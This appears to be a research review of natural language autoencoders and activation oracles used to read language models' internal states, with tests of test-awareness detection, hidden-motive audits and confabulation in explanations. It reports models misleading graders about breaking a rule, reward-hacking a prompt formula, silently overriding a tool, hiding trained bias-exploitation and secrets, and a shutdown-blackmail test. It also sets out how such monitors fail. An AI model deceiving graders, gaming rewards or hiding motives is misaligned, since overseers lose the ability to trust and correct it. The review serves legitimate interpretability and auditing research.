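In another case, a faulty calculator tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary latent contributes to an output, supported this account. A latent for "ends in 91" had more influence on the answer than one for "ends in 92".

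An investigator might have guessed these causes without an NLA. To test this, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described four of the behaviours to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes. They asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. The table shows how often the cause reported in the NLA study was the first guess and how often it was among the first three.

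| Behaviour | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignoring the faulty tool | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completing the rhyming couplet | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The comparison may be slightly generous to the guessers. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and earlier work had already published the finding about rhymes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected the cause of the repeated wrong answer, a memorised problem with an incorrect solution, before they used an NLA. An NLA can still help an investigator decide which guess to check first. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues expect that a leading language model will rarely fail to produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, they argue, it is important to get better at telling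 which hypothesis is correct. They still think tools that generate hypotheses are useful for other work, such as finding what is odd about a deliberately altered model.

### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Editing an explanation can test whether the original described something that affects the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstruct an activation from each version and subtract one reconstruction from the other. They then scale the difference and add it to the model's real activation at one token. If the original explanation describes a state that affects the output, the output should change in line with the edit.

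In the carrot-couplet test, which succeeded about half the time, the edit changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became about equally common endings. Some lines were incoherent, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Because the edited text contained "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

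A second experiment avoids this problem. It followed a finding about Claude Mythos Preview, which was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer code) in one training task. The model used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The explanations contained reasoning about how to mislead a grader that did not appear in the model's written output.

To study this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then had a user ask for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number, although it always gave an odd one without the formula. The researchers took five explanations from the end of the formula, changed mentions of reward to mentions of penalty, and averaged the resulting vectors. Adding this average at the same token produced odd answers more often than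 adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't include the numbers the model would choose, so it can't have worked just by making particular words more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt that penalises even numbers. The activation would then influence the choice, but it might represent the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer rather than a belief. A useful control would be to make the same edit in text that the verbalizer had not written. If that worked equally well, the effect would show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence about penalties into a vector that changes the choice, but not that the original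 explanation was accurate. The behaviour is also fragile. It changes with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. A model may have this suspicion without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, but a text explanation of its representations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

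To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. A grader decided whether each token's explanation referred to a test or benchmark. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for suspicion in what the model had written.

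The researchers compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. In the internal coding sessions they used as a control, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% as an approximate noise level. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for conversations on Claude.ai.

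A rate just above the 5% threshold doesn't mean much, because chance could easily produce it. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 50 transcripts would contain at least three flagged ones (6%) about a third of the time. The rates of 16% and 26% are harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers also changed conditions that should affect the model's suspicion:

- They added a vector to the activations that represented the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the awareness.
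- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results and the comparison with ordinary use show that the measure responds to differences between tests and real conversations, but not that it measures a belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would produce the same pattern. Some of the explanations counted as aware fit this objection, such as one that described the text only as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. Adding the vector is a more specific test, because its two prompts differ mainly in whether they mention testing. But the researchers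 added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have described the vector itself rather than any suspicion it caused.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rate also depends on how many tokens they read. If the explanations were independent and 0.6% of them mentioned a test, reading 50 explanations per transcript would flag 26% of transcripts, while reading 200 would flag 70%. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, partly because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

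A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might notice clues it had missed earlier, or might answer dishonestly. A verbalizer receives only one activation at a time, so it has less scope for new inferences. A linear probe has the same advantage and takes far less compute.

### Auditing a model with a planted motive

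The auditing experiment tests whether explanations help a program discover something researchers hid in a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending doctors. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

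An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target. In different runs, it could talk to the target, read NLA explanations, inspect the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or search the target's training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the target knew its odd habits were exploiting documented biases in reward models, so listing the habits was not enough.

Agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% without it. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found explanations that connected this to known reward-model biases. The NLA also increased the win rate when agents could search all the training data. It didn't help when they could search only the data from the first training stage, because a query such as "reward model" quickly led them to the invented study.

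The SAE didn't reliably help in any combination of tools. It had latents for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both the SAE and the NLA on ordinary text without the invented study. The SAE had to learn its dictionary from that text, whereas the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Auditors of a real model could give an NLA the same advantage by starting it from a copy of that model.

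Other features of the experiment would be harder to reproduce in a real audit. Earlier work on the same target had shown which layer represented reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA there. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading instructions to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier instructions had undervalued such evidence. The change seems reasonable, but it probably benefits agents with an NLA.

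Even with the NLA, agents without training data failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped them recognise what the odd habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

### Asking set questions with activation oracles

Researchers don't choose what an NLA's verbalizer describes, so its description may omit the property they care about. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer specific questions about activations. Each oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and one placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers scale each activation to the length of the vector at its placeholder and add it to that vector.

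The oracles build on LatentQA, the question-answering method mentioned earlier, but use more varied training data. Some examples are questions about an assistant's instructions, and others are classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions. In a third group, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens of text before or after the activations. About a million examples were enough, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten processor-hours. Unlike an NLA's explanation, an oracle's answer doesn't have to contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

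Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. In a version of the game Taboo, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. Another model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that type. But for one of the three kinds of secret, methods that only prompt the model did better than the oracle. The most successful prompt began a message with "The secret is" for the model to complete.

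Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles that started from parts of trained NLAs answered questions better than ones that started from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. However, more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and training a model to reproduce the preceding text was often competitive and required less compute.

They also found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about ten percentage points. When they asked why a model had given an answer about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle might answer yes because the idea seems plausible. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian without such a question is stronger evidence, although the verbalizer can still be wrong.

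### Whether explanations add anything to the input

An explanation might seem to describe the target model when it only combines the input text with the verbalizer's general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information that is available from a model's internal state but not from its input or from prompting the model. The paper tests two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of a language model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy on LatentQA's questions.

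One common test consists of questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model, given only the input text and the question, also answered 64% correctly. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks. A method can therefore score well on this test by recovering the input and answering the question without using knowledge stored in the target model.

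In their next experiment, they trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that these models had learned facts the verbalizer had not. They then asked the verbalizer about each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and game. The table gives LIT's accuracy across these six questions.

| What the target had learned | What the verbalizer had learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
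| Facts that fit the people's names | Nothing about them | 1–72% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | Nothing about them | 0–8% |
| Made-up countries, foods and so on | Nothing about them | 0% |
| Made-up countries, foods and so on | The same kind of facts | 15–33% |
| Nothing about them | Made-up countries, foods and so on | 12–45% |

The verbalizer did well only when it could guess the answer from the name or had learned the facts itself. In the last row, the target did not know the facts, so a verbalizer that described only the target's knowledge should have scored zero. Part of the verbalizer's actual score in that row may come from guessing, because each question in the last two rows had at most ten possible answers, and always choosing the same one could score 10% or more.

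Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but their concern applies to the auditing experiment. The verbalizer there was a copy of the altered model, so a mention of the invented Oxford study could have come from its own weights rather than the activation. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but the uncertainty about its source makes it weaker evidence of what the activation contained. The activation oracles' successes in Taboo, however, probably did depend on information in the activations, because the oracles had never trained on models with secrets and the secret words weren't in the prompts.

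CHIVE, a benchmark by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, compares several tools with the transcript alone on behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range when explaining a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. An automated investigator searches real conversations for such surprising behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments of this kind on each case.

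Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Another language model, the predictor, receives the transcript and the proposed edit and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. It can also call a tool up to five times, each time using an NLA or SAE to read up to 32 positions.

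The table gives AUROC scores for 1,294 questions about Gemma 3 27B. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" question than to a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
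| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors overall. More tool calls, more positions and better prompts did not change this, and the results for Qwen3-8B were similar. The predictors used the tools' output, but it misled them about as often as it helped. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

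In one of the failures, for example, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on Twitch, a streaming site, although the user had not named one. Gemma had copied the default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. Because the explanations mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one, the predictor incorrectly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 questions where the edit changed the behaviour, the explanations said that the edited part caused the behaviour in only three cases (0.6%). Weaker clues to a connection appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these clues to a prediction from the transcript raised its score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the predictor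 could already work out.

This is consistent with the auditing result. In that test, the planted motive was easy to notice because it appeared in the explanations but not in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is a visible feature of the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which feature matters. The benchmark also excludes experiments such as editing an explanation and adding the resulting vector, because these could come close to revealing the answer.

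Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by trying the edit, so the benchmark stands in for questions that can't be checked this way. As examples, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point to Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Both describe using interpretability tools to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested, reasoning about graders, or negative emotions that the model doesn't express. Most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

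## Whether the claims in text explanations are true

Reconstruction training doesn't check whether an explanation's claims are true, so a fluent explanation can contain false claims and mislead its reader. Researchers have measured how often the claims are false, whether a false claim lowers the reconstruction score, and whether different training helps. Nearly all of this work is on claims about the source text, since anyone can check those by reading the text.

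### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying clauses, which pick out an activation, from characterizing clauses, which state what the activation does. In their example, one clause links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other is the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second clause would not affect the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not affect it either.

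They accept that a characterizing clause can affect the score, as the steering experiment with rewards and penalties suggests. But the score rises if the clause moves the reconstruction closer to the activation and falls if it moves the reconstruction further away, whether or not the clause is true.

Training might remove false claims even though nobody labels them. The reconstructor learns that explanations about dogs go with activations from texts about dogs, so a false claim about cats should usually make the reconstruction worse. This effect is most plausible for claims about the source text, which the starting summaries describe directly. The summaries contain only guesses about the model's reasons, so the reconstructor has less chance to learn which claims about those reasons are true.

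Šekrst and Geld report that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the source text and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, which supports the objection. But deleting false claims related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims help the reconstructor. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

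A false claim can still help reconstruction if some of what it implies is true. If an explanation names a Korean king whom the text never mentions, the name still indicates that the text is about Korean history, and the reconstructor can use that information. Deleting the claim removes that information along with the mistake.

### How many claims lack support

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations usually get the theme of a text right even when they get its details wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhang and Turner (2026) reported that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. This may be why explanations helped in the auditing experiment, where the agents needed to recognise a theme rather than a name.

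Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation because true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. However, Lek and colleagues note that confabulation did not decrease and remained substantial. Each explanation receives a single reward, which may be too coarse a signal to reduce false claims when true ones help only slightly more.

Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the same four released NLAs they used in their prediction tests. This time, their judge also received the source text up to the position of the activation. It split each explanation into separate claims and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the relevant passage when it marked a claim as supported or contradicted. The table combines contradicted and unsupported claims.

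| Target model | Claims without support | Share of the explanation they occupy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

In one example, the source text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The explanation conveys that the text is about a person's real name, but it gives three different names, all wrong.

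These rates measure whether the text supports the claims, which is not quite the same as whether the claims are true of the activation. The judge skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, so it would not count the prediction that the carrot couplet would end in "rabbit" against an explanation, but it would count the invented header "Foolish poetry!" A claim that the user is Russian could count as unsupported even if the network did represent the user that way, but this doesn't explain most invented names and quotations.

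### Does confabulation grow during training?

Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs with Anthropic's method and found that confabulation increased, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no clear change. The reported correlations with the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are high: 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters. But these correlations are with an index that also includes bad writing:

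index = ½ × (unsupported share now / unsupported share at the start) + ½ × (writing defects now / writing defects at the start)

Writing defects include unclear sentences, contradictions and needless repetition. Suppose the unsupported share rises from 72% to 80% and defects rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per explanation, roughly as much as in these experiments. The index then rises from 1 to about 1.81, and more than 90% of the increase comes from the writing defects. Any two quantities that rise steadily during the same training run will also be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

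Late in training, however, the share of claims that were unsupported and the share of text those claims occupied were up to 11 percentage points higher than at the start. Zhang and Turner found a similar trend in Qwen2.5-7B, using a different judge.

Several differences could explain why the Claude models behaved differently. They are probably more capable than the models in the reruns, and the two largest models in the table above have the lowest rates. Lek and colleagues trained on documents of at least 128 tokens but measured confabulation on texts from classification tasks, and a verbalizer trained on long documents may describe surrounding text that doesn't exist when given a short one. The judges also differed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not released their evaluation code. Training details matter even for the same model, since the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an unsupported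 share of 92.6% and the rerun had 83.7%.

### Starting from false summaries

Zhang and Turner tested how much the explanations depend on the summaries that Claude writes for the start of training. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that for one of them they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises the results:

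| Starting summaries | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs' final scores are nearly equal, although one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made claims slightly more plausible in the NLA that started from false summaries, but less plausible in the ordinary one. The study used one small model and didn't show that its judge, another language model, was reliable.

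Training did remove some kinds of useless text. In another version, Zhang and Turner had Claude add to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation and takes up space in an explanation of limited length. A false claim that varies with the activation can still be informative, so reconstruction training may keep it.

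It is less clear how an NLA can reach an FVE of 0.68 with almost no plausible claims. A few accurate fragments may account for most of that score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and in a separate run, an NLA that learned to write only the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor has learned to decode.

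### Changing one claim at a time

To find out which claims the reconstruction depends on, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* changes them one by one in explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picks out the specific claims in an explanation and rewrites one of them, leaving the rest alone. The reconstructor then receives both versions. The score is

(cosine similarity − chance) / (1 − chance)

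where chance is the average similarity between a reconstruction and the wrong activation. The original explanations scored 0.84. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Each rewrite must change a single claim and nothing else. One language model did this in only 68.4% of its edits, and its larger edits made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The audit therefore used a different model, which got 99.3% of its edits right.

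The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test misses claims that matter. In a control experiment where a topic was definitely present in the activation, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit had the same detection rate, the true share would be 2.1% divided by 0.28, or about 7.5%. This is only a rough guide because the two tests are very different. The audit can also miss a grounded claim that the explanation repeats. If two passages mention a school, for example, changing one of them makes the reconstruction only slightly worse.

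If a claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim may not make the reconstruction any worse. In one of the paper's experiments, about 75% of claims in randomly sampled explanations were false. The low share of grounded claims is therefore partly due to how often the verbalizer gets details wrong, and it doesn't show that correct details would have no effect on the reconstruction.

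Most of the score comes from the explanation's general meaning. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of the score, while hiding its content words left only 4%. After a correction for chance, linear probes recovered the general topic from a single activation about 18% of the time, but specific facts only about 6%. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation or hard to read from it, and the verbalizer guesses them.

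Two training methods rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but the audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had apparently learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that increased the reward. Sampling five explanations and having a separate judge pick the most truthful one lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

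### False words with a private meaning

The same paper shows that a reconstruction can depend on a claim because the claim is part of a private code. The experiments used small language models trained on stories from a fixed template, so that the researchers would know exactly what each activation could contain. In one template, a story gives a name, a place and an object before the point where the researcher records the activation. The activity and the ending come after that point, so the activation cannot contain them.

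One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, and later mentioned juggling and a bead. The verbalizer's explanation scored 0.94, but it described Mia at a market with a mirror, where she paints and finds a shell. The table shows how much changing each word lowered the score.

| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
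| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" can't describe the activity, because the model had not yet reached it. The verbalizer and reconstructor must have come to use the word for something else, much as a score for "red wings" can leak information about a bird's species.

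False words of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that their meaning was private, the paper scored the explanations with a second reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of grounded claims in the affected parts of the template fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse at reading explanations.

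It is uncertain how common such codes are in ordinary NLAs. The template requires a word in every position, even when the activation contains nothing relevant to that position, so those words can be used for other purposes. A verbalizer that writes open-ended text doesn't have to fill such positions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a released NLA for a private code in its wording by having another model paraphrase its explanations. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation of a different conversation would, though about 5% of paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far. Like the earlier rewriting tests, this is good evidence against a code in the exact words but not against one in the content.

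Swapping reconstructors is a better test. The paper cites Anurin, who gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The swap lowered reconstruction fidelity by roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of that gain may therefore depend on private conventions between a verbalizer and its own reconstructor, but fidelity may also have dropped because the two models represent the same text differently.

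### Choosing between rival accounts

A reader who relies on an explanation often needs to choose between two descriptions that differ in one respect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this choice on 40 real conversations, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor converts each description into a vector, and the test selects the description whose vector is closer to the real activation.

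The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. In the harder test, another language model changed one claim in the original and kept 96% to 98% of the wording. For example, one explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so chance could explain it. Changing two or four claims gave similar results.

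One claim has so little influence because changing it moves the reconstruction only slightly, and nearly at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new error is approximately √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees, which matches the increase of 0.06 degrees mentioned earlier. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true increases the error by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true explanation lowers the reconstruction score far more than changing one word to make a claim false.

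The test may still give a weak signal of whether a claim is true. When the researcher replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that the claim became false, the original won between 48% and 51% of comparisons. The difference between this and 60.2% suggests such a signal, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

A more serious problem is that the test assumes the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from the released NLA for this model lacked support, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims. If the original claim was true only 20% of the time, a reconstructor that always chose a true claim over a false one, and picked at random between two false ones, would score 60% (20% plus half of 80%). We therefore can't tell from the result whether the reconstructor is insensitive to truth or the explanations contained too few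 true claims. In either case, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that any single claim is true.

The cosine score may also miss information in the reconstructor's output. A small classifier trained on that output scored 0.903 at telling original explanations from altered ones, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. Those alterations were of a different kind from the rival accounts, and the paper does not apply the classifier to the rival accounts.

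### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that the reconstructor outputs a single vector. If several activations fit an explanation, the best it can do is point towards their average. For vectors of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2 × (length of the average activation that fits the explanation)

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of these directions. But right and left average to zero, as all four directions do, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the explanation. Training therefore can't reward the verbalizer for writing "horizontal", even when it's true.

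Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling, almost as close to "up", at (0, 1), as to "right". The table gives the error of the best estimate when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction on this scale.

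| Explanation | Expected error without the noisy copy | Squared error with the noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" (true) | 2 | 0.01 |
| "Vertical" (false) | 2 | 1.78 |

With the noisy copy, the true explanation helps and the false one hurts. If the copy has very little noise, it reveals the activation and makes the explanation unnecessary. If it has too much, it is useless and the problem with averages returns. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels, which gives a reward related to the probability that the model assigns to the real activation given the explanation.

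The table compares Flow-NLA with the researchers' reruns of the usual training. The behaviour score is the one from the prediction tests described earlier.

| Target model | Claims without support, usual training | Claims without support, Flow-NLA | Behaviour score, usual training | Behaviour score, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
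| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 69.6% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points, and it produced fewer writing defects on all three models. Accuracy on classification questions stayed within about one point, so the explanations can't have improved just by becoming vague. But most claims still lack support. Much of the benefit comes from preventing the increase in unsupported claims that the usual training causes, and their share ends near or below its starting level.

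Lek and colleagues warn that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording that helps predict the activation. They also changed other parts of the training, such as scoring explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, so the improvement may not be due to the reward alone.

### Training the target model to be readable

If the activation doesn't contain a detail, no verbalizer can report it reliably. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore proposes changing the target model with a method called RECAP. The researcher chooses some content in advance, such as the names in a story, and adds simple linear predictors that try to read it from the activation. The target model then trains to minimise

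language-modelling loss + *w* × prediction error

where *w* sets the importance of keeping the content readable. An NLA trained afterwards on this model should find it easier to describe that content correctly.

In the template stories with RECAP, new verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. Verbalizers still made false claims about events after the recorded activation, but the reconstructions no longer depended on those claims. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

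The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, where the chosen content was whether any of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. When the verbalizer named such a word, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without RECAP. The language-modelling loss rose by about 0.01, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A separate linear probe identified the words more precisely than the verbalizer did, so the probe is a better choice for someone who only wants to know about those words.

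The probe can also check the verbalizer's claims. It gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. This is useful to an auditor who wants to read open-ended explanations but needs to verify a few kinds of claim.

RECAP has the same limitation as a list of named concepts, because someone has to choose the content beforehand. On Pythia, RECAP made content outside the list no easier to read. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the added predictors. A model can also store a fact without using it. Altering the chosen content in the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so RECAP can support claims that the content is present but not claims about what the model does with it.

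A simpler approach, training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, made the problem worse. The model predicted text as well as before, but new probes could no longer recover details that were readable before the training. The reconstructions omit those details, so training the activations to resemble them removes the details from the activations too.

### Checking a claim by other means

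*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests adding a contrastive term to NLA training that applies a penalty unless a true explanation outscores a false one by a set margin. With a margin of 0.05, a true explanation scoring 0.900 and a false one scoring 0.899 would give a penalty of 0.049. The paper does not test this. The method would also need explanations known to be true, and few existing explanations are. True explanations could be drawn from the source text, but Lek and colleagues caution that training on the source would bias explanations away from what the activation alone reveals.

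A simpler precaution with existing NLAs is to check whether a claim appears in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims are more likely to be true. Information in the activations tends to recur across explanations, while invented details tend to vary. For example, suppose 25% of claims are true, and true claims reappear at the next token 50% of the time, compared with 10% for false claims. A claim that reappears then has a 62.5% chance of being true. But the same verbalizer writes every explanation, so this check won't catch a mistake or private code that it uses consistently.

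Šekrst and Geld want explanations to separate identifying claims from characterizing ones, so readers can see which kind the reconstruction score supports. The measured rate of confabulation about the text should be used as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. For audits, they would require characterizing claims to pass the editing test described earlier. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the claim stays unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the resulting vector should alter the model's behaviour as the claim predicts. This test would still need the control suggested earlier, in which the same edit is made to text that the verbalizer did not write.

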